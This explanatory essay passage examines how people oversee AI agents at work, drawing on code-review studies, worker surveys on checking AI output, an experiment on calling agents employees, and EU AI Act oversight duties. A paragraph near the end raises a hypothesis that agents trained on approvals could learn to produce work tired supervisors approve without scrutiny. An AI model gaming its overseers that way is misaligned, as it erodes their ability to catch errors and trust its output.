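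A follow-up with the same data gives some reason to doubt that reviewers had become careless. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, found that comments did not become less varied, less technical or less likely to ask for something specific. The average comment length also barely changed, from 17.6 words to 17.5. Careless reviewers might have written vaguer comments. But many comments were only a few words long, which leaves little room to detect a decline, and the analysis does not cover problems that reviewers never noticed.

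Interviews provide more direct evidence of complacency. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026), which cites the original review study, interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans that coding agents propose. Six skimmed the plans, limited their reading time or passed quickly through the review. One said that repeated confirmations had trained them to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes". But another spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the resulting code line by line. A quick approval can therefore mean that someone is checking the work at a later stage, which a count of approvals would not show.

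### Telling learning from complacency

The most useful missing figure is the error rate among approved work. The invented example below shows why counting approvals and objections isn't enough. At first, 30 of an agent's 100 changes are faulty, and the reviewer catches 80% of those. The other columns show three situations that might exist a few months later. For simplicity, the reviewer always approves sound changes.

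| Per 100 changes | At first | Agent improves | Reviewer gets careless | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty changes | 30 | 15 | 30 | 10 |
| Share of faulty changes caught | 80% | 80% | 40% | 40% |
| Objections | 24 | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Approvals | 76 | 88 | 88 | 96 |
| Faulty changes approved | 6 | 3 | 18 | 6 |
| Error rate among approved changes | 8% | 3% | 20% | 6% |

Approvals rise from 76 to 88 and objections halve whether the agent improves or the reviewer gets careless, so someone who saw only the review records could not tell which had happened. But the error rate among approved changes falls to 3% if the agent improves and rises to 20% if the reviewer gets careless.

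Neither code review study has this figure. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* says that defect rates after the code was accepted would be the cleanest test, but the dataset does not include them. Anyone who collects them should follow early and late changes for the same length of time. Otherwise, defects in the early changes will have had longer to appear, and the later reviews will look better than they were.

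The last column of the table shows a limit of this test. The reviewer now misses most of the faulty changes, but the agent has improved so much that only 6% of approved changes are faulty, slightly less than at first. To detect these misses, a second reviewer would have to examine a random sample of all the changes, including the rejected ones, without knowing the first reviewer's decisions. Planted errors could also be used to measure the share that the reviewer catches.

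Even then, checking less isn't necessarily complacency, because each check is worth less when an agent makes fewer mistakes. In the last column, the reviewer lets through six faulty changes per 100, instead of the two that would have got through with the original level of care. Whether the time saved is worth four extra faults depends on how much harm those faults do.

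## Who does the checking work, and who answers for the errors?

A reviewer who checks less saves time, but a colleague or customer may have to deal with the errors that get through. An organisation that uses agents therefore has to decide who checks their work, how much time to allow for checking, and who is responsible for missed errors.

### "Botsitting"

*The Work AI Index 2026* (Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues, 2026) uses "botsitting" for the work of making AI usable, such as giving it background information, checking its output and fixing its mistakes. It reports that workers spend 6.4 hours a week botsitting. The figure comes from a survey of 6,000 full-time workers in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia who do most of their work on a computer. The sample leaned towards senior staff, technology firms and people who use AI.

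The survey ran in December 2025 and January 2026. Glean, which published the results, sells an AI platform to companies, so it has a commercial interest in some findings, including that people do less botsitting when their company's AI tools have better access to context.

Only part of the 6.4 hours of botsitting is checking. Workers spent 2.3 hours giving AI context, 2.2 hours supervising its output, 1.7 hours debugging and the rest on other tasks. They also estimated that AI automation saved them about 11 hours a week, but it is unclear whether they had already subtracted the botsitting. If not, the net saving would be 4.6 hours, which is still over 40% of their estimate, although Hinds and colleagues write that botsitting is swallowing the gains.

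Some botsitting is also worth doing, so a manager who tried to eliminate it might lose useful checks. People who said AI had improved both their productivity and the quality of their work spent 40% of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33% for those who reported less benefit.

Checking is hard to budget for because it has no obvious end. Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering quoted in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors* (Wilkins, 2026), points out that people usually know when something they are making is done. Someone checking AI output doesn't know whether it contains an error, or where. The invoice clerk can see when all 40 rows are full, but has to decide when to stop checking them.

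### How many people pass on unchecked work?

Hinds and colleagues also report that 69% of AI users admit to "botshitting", defined as passing on AI-generated work that the user hasn't verified, doesn't fully understand or can't confidently stand behind. The 69% are those who admitted to at least one of several behaviours, and the ones listed in the report include using unapproved AI tools (38%) and blaming AI for one's own mistakes (28%). The total could apparently include someone who checks every figure but uses a tool their employer hasn't approved, so it doesn't measure how many people skip checks.

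Asked a narrower question, a smaller share (39%) said they sometimes deliver AI-assisted work they don't fully check. If both percentages refer to the same group of people, at least 30% of AI users count as botshitters but did not admit to incomplete checks. The 39% is an average across industries, and the share was 28% in professional services, 32% in healthcare and 42% in construction. People may check more where errors are more serious, but staff in those industries may also be less willing to admit that they don't check everything.

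Three other surveys used different questions. Resume Now's *AI Oversight Gap Report* covers more than 1,000 employed US adults. Fortune (2026) reported on a survey of 2,037 working US adults for WalkMe, a software company. The third, described in CPA Practice Advisor's *Workplace Trust in AI*, was about how people make decisions at work.

| Source | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
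| Hinds and colleagues | At least one of several behaviours, including some unrelated to checking | 69% |
| Hinds and colleagues | Sometimes delivering AI-assisted work they don't fully check | 39% |
| Resume Now | Rarely or only occasionally reviewing AI output before using it | 35% |
| Fortune | Passing off AI-generated work as their own | 32.5% |
| CPA Practice Advisor | Relying first on their own judgment, a coworker or a manager when making a decision | 97% |

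The 35% is more worrying than the 39%, although it is slightly lower, because it covers people who usually don't review the output at all. The 39% includes people who check nearly everything but occasionally skip a page. The 97% is consistent with both figures, since a manager might decide without AI to offer a supplier new terms, then send an AI-written letter without reading it.

*'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* (Cawley, 2026), a TechRadar article from October 2026, went further, saying in its headline that "barely any workers" verify information from AI. Resume Now's figure leaves about 65% who say they review output more often than occasionally. The wording may explain some of the gap, since verifying information could mean looking up a source, while reviewing output could mean reading it through once.

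All these figures are self-reported and cover AI tools in general, including chatbots. But Hinds and colleagues found that people who use several agents were 1.3 times as likely to admit to botshitting, after accounting for their role, industry and how much they used AI.

They also argue that better tools make people more careless. Their evidence is that users of ChatGPT and Claude reported both the largest productivity gains and the most botshitting. But compared with Claude users, more ChatGPT users reported productivity gains (67% against 59%) and fewer admitted to botshitting at least monthly (71% against 92%), which is the reverse of that pattern. Almost all Claude users (99.5%) also used other AI tools, so it is hard to attribute their habits to Claude.

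### When review can't keep up

Company records show more directly what happens when AI creates more work to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a mid-sized software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer within a year. The company did not limit developers' spending on AI tools.

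| | Before | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed automatically by AI | about 19% | about 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The company also had more active developers by the end, so total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 later. Those with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, but those that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

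The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The reviewers don't seem to have become lazier; they did about as much detailed review as before, but received more work than they could examine that closely.

Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and the AI reviewers may have caught many of the errors that people would have found.

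But reverts are an incomplete measure. A team reverts a change only if someone notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo it rather than write a fix. Code that works but is hard to maintain may never be reverted. If fewer people read the code, some faults may also take longer to find.

Reverts can become a smaller share of pull requests even as their number rises. He et al. estimate that each developer's reverts grew to 1.4 times their previous level, while all pull requests grew to 1.8 times. A developer who once had 5 reverts among 100 pull requests would now have 7 among 180, a fall from 5% to 3.9%. For the invoice clerk, the equivalent would be to judge quality by how many spreadsheets the company had to redo. Until the supplier complained, that count would miss a duplicate invoice marked as paid.

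### Who ends up doing the review?

For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company, most of whom had heavy review loads, and surveyed another 2,590. Among those who could compare their work before and after AI-assisted coding, 56% found it harder to keep up with the volume of reviews and 22% found it easier.

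Some of the work had moved from authors to reviewers. Of those asked, 49% said authors who couldn't explain or justify their changes had become more common, while 26% said less common. One interviewee had spent a long time correcting an author's AI through review comments, and felt there was "zero responsibility on the authors". Another used to review code less strictly if it came from a colleague whose code usually worked. Now they couldn't tell how much of the code the colleague had written or read, so they had to examine all of it as if an intern had written it.

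The survey did not support every complaint. For instance, respondents said authors left their comments unaddressed less often than before. Only about 9% of contacted developers responded, and people struggling with reviews may have been more likely to take part.

Most respondents thought AI had improved the quality and speed of their own reviews, but those who used AI for reviews had slightly more trouble keeping up than those who didn't. Newman and colleagues think large workloads may have led people to try AI, which is more plausible than AI making the workload worse.

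They recommend that authors go through a round of AI review before asking a colleague to look at a change. This seems sensible because the person who gave the agent its task knows what the work is for, and can correct obvious misunderstandings before anyone else sees them. The clerk should also look at the awkward invoices before passing the spreadsheet to the accountant.

Managers also need to include review in their plans. One interviewee complained that leaders assumed AI could finish a job in 40 minutes, and that code review is "not factored into anything". Senior staff may be especially likely to underestimate the need for review. A survey reported in *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) found that executives trust AI more than rank-and-file workers do.

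### Calling an agent an employee

Some companies give an agent a name and a job title and list it on their organisation chart. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects how managers check the agent's work. Three of the four work at a research institute belonging to the consulting firm BCG. The paper's invented example is "Heath Ledger", a finance agent that matches invoices to purchase orders and recommends which to pay. A human manager signs off the payments.

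The researchers first surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 23% said their organisation listed AI agents on a chart of its staff or workflows. In a later session, managers had 20 minutes to review up to five job descriptions or budget documents that contained deliberate errors. Everyone in the same field got the same documents, but the researchers told each person, at random, that the drafts came from an AI tool they had used, an AI employee called ALEX-3 who reported to them, or a human employee called Alex. The analysis included 813 managers.

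The main measure of accuracy was the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged items that were real errors, with recall, the share of real errors that the manager flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a document has ten errors and a manager flags five items, four of them correctly, the manager has a precision of 80%, a recall of 40% and an F1 score of about 0.53. The table shows how results changed when the researchers described the AI as an employee instead of a tool.

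| Outcome | All managers | Managers whose organisations list agents |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | −0.004 | −0.069 |
| Requests for another review | +2.6 points | +22.1 points |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | −1.7 points | −9.3 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI | +3.2 points | +8.4 points |

Among all managers, none of the main differences was statistically significant. The label seems to have mattered only to managers whose organisations already listed agents on a chart. Their F1 score fell by about 16%, from an average of 0.44.

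BCG's website summary, *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), leaves out this limit. It refers to a study of more than 1,200 managers and reports that individual accountability fell by 9 points and the AI's rose by 8, which match the figures for the smaller group. It also reports that managers found 18% fewer errors. Someone who read only this summary would expect the label to affect managers in any company.

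The result for the smaller group is also uncertain. If 23% of the 813 managers came from organisations that listed agents, only about 60 of them saw each description of the drafts. Wiles and colleagues found that company size, industry and managers' own use of AI did not produce the same pattern, but these organisations may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure. The figures come from a preliminary draft dated March 2026, and a later version appeared in July, according to HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*.

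The experiment also shows how checking can spread to other people. When managers could request another review without penalty, 98% of those in the comparison group did so. When an unnecessary request reduced their reward, 45% did. In an ordinary company, a manager who requests a second review usually faces no penalty, and a colleague does the work. Some of the extra requests for ALEX-3's drafts may have been sensible, though. The researchers rewarded requests from managers who had found fewer than half the errors, and managers in the affected group had found fewer.

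An agent can't answer for its mistakes as an employee can. "It's not like we're going to penalize the AI", one manager told the researchers. At another manager's organisation, people would ask why an agent called Kevin had made a mistake, according to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy. This wording makes it easy to forget that someone chose to use Kevin and someone else approved the result. Wiles and colleagues suggest naming a person who is ultimately responsible for each agent's work. For the invoice agent, the clerk could be responsible for the matches and the finance manager for the payments.

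Managers whose leaders presented AI as a teammate or employee also reported less trust in how their organisation would use it, and more concern about their jobs. But this comes from the survey, so it can't show that the presentation caused the distrust. In the experiment, describing the AI as an employee did not make managers more worried about job security.

### Do supervisors lose the skills they need?

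Naming a responsible person is of limited use if that person can no longer recognise an error. Mitchell and colleagues write that "oversight degrades the overseer", and they expect people who use agents for a long time to lose the ability to recognise errors.

Their evidence includes studies that link regular use of AI to weaker critical thinking, reports from developers who feel distant from the code they have to review, and early findings of lower brain connectivity among people who used language models to write essays. This evidence makes a loss of skill plausible, but brain connectivity doesn't measure how well someone finds errors.

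Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on people's approvals, and tired supervisors approve anything that reads smoothly, agents could get better at producing work that people approve without looking closely. This concern is reasonable wherever companies treat approval as proof of quality, but it is only a hypothesis so far.

In Newman and colleagues' survey of people who review AI-assisted work every day, 62% said review felt less like an opportunity for mentoring, while 19% disagreed. That could leave junior developers with fewer chances to learn. But respondents were almost evenly split on whether review had become less useful for keeping up an understanding of the code.

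Mitchell and colleagues propose that people maintain their skills by regularly doing the work without AI, rotating between tasks, and sometimes recording their own answer before seeing the agent's. Employers should also plant errors for checkers to find, avoid output targets that discourage careful checking, and not put anyone who benefits from approving the work in charge of oversight. Some of these ideas come from research on other kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues call for further work to evaluate them with agents.

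The proposals have drawbacks. Matching ten of the 40 invoices by hand each month for practice would take the clerk 15 minutes, more than a third of the 39 minutes that an unwatched agent saves. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that another proposal, tracking how fast people review work, could become workplace surveillance.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that agents take actions rather than returning results for people to judge, and are improving too quickly for people to adjust. A stronger version of the objection is that people may lose one skill while gaining a more useful one. A clerk who gets slower at matching invoices may get better at recognising the agent's typical mistakes. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 71% of developers said their reviews had shifted towards broader questions such as design and intent,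 which may matter more than spotting small errors.

This is a good reply for routine work, where errors are frequent enough for people to learn from them. It is weaker for rare and serious failures, which give supervisors little practice. Bainbridge's plant operators had this problem. Regular work by hand seems most likely to be worth the time as preparation for such failures. A company might not need its clerk to match ordinary invoices quickly, but it needs someone who would recognise a fraudulent one.

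### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that develop AI systems the Act classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Mitchell and colleagues list the abilities the Act expects of overseers, including watching for anomalies, interpreting the output, intervening, and overriding or disregarding the result. Overseers must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when it is wrong.

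Article 26 applies to organisations that use high-risk systems, including employers. They must follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and generally keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Before using such a system in the workplace, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives.

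An agent that ranks job applicants or evaluates employees' performance would generally be high-risk under the Act, while one that only matches supplier invoices normally would not. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, most of the high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, so an employer needs to confirm which date now applies to its system.

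Article 26 does not set a maximum number of cases per overseer. If an agent ranks 500 job applicants and a trained recruiter has an hour to review the list, that leaves about seven seconds for each applicant. The recruiter may have the authority to override any ranking, but has no time to find out which ones are wrong. The employer would struggle to argue that it had provided the necessary support.
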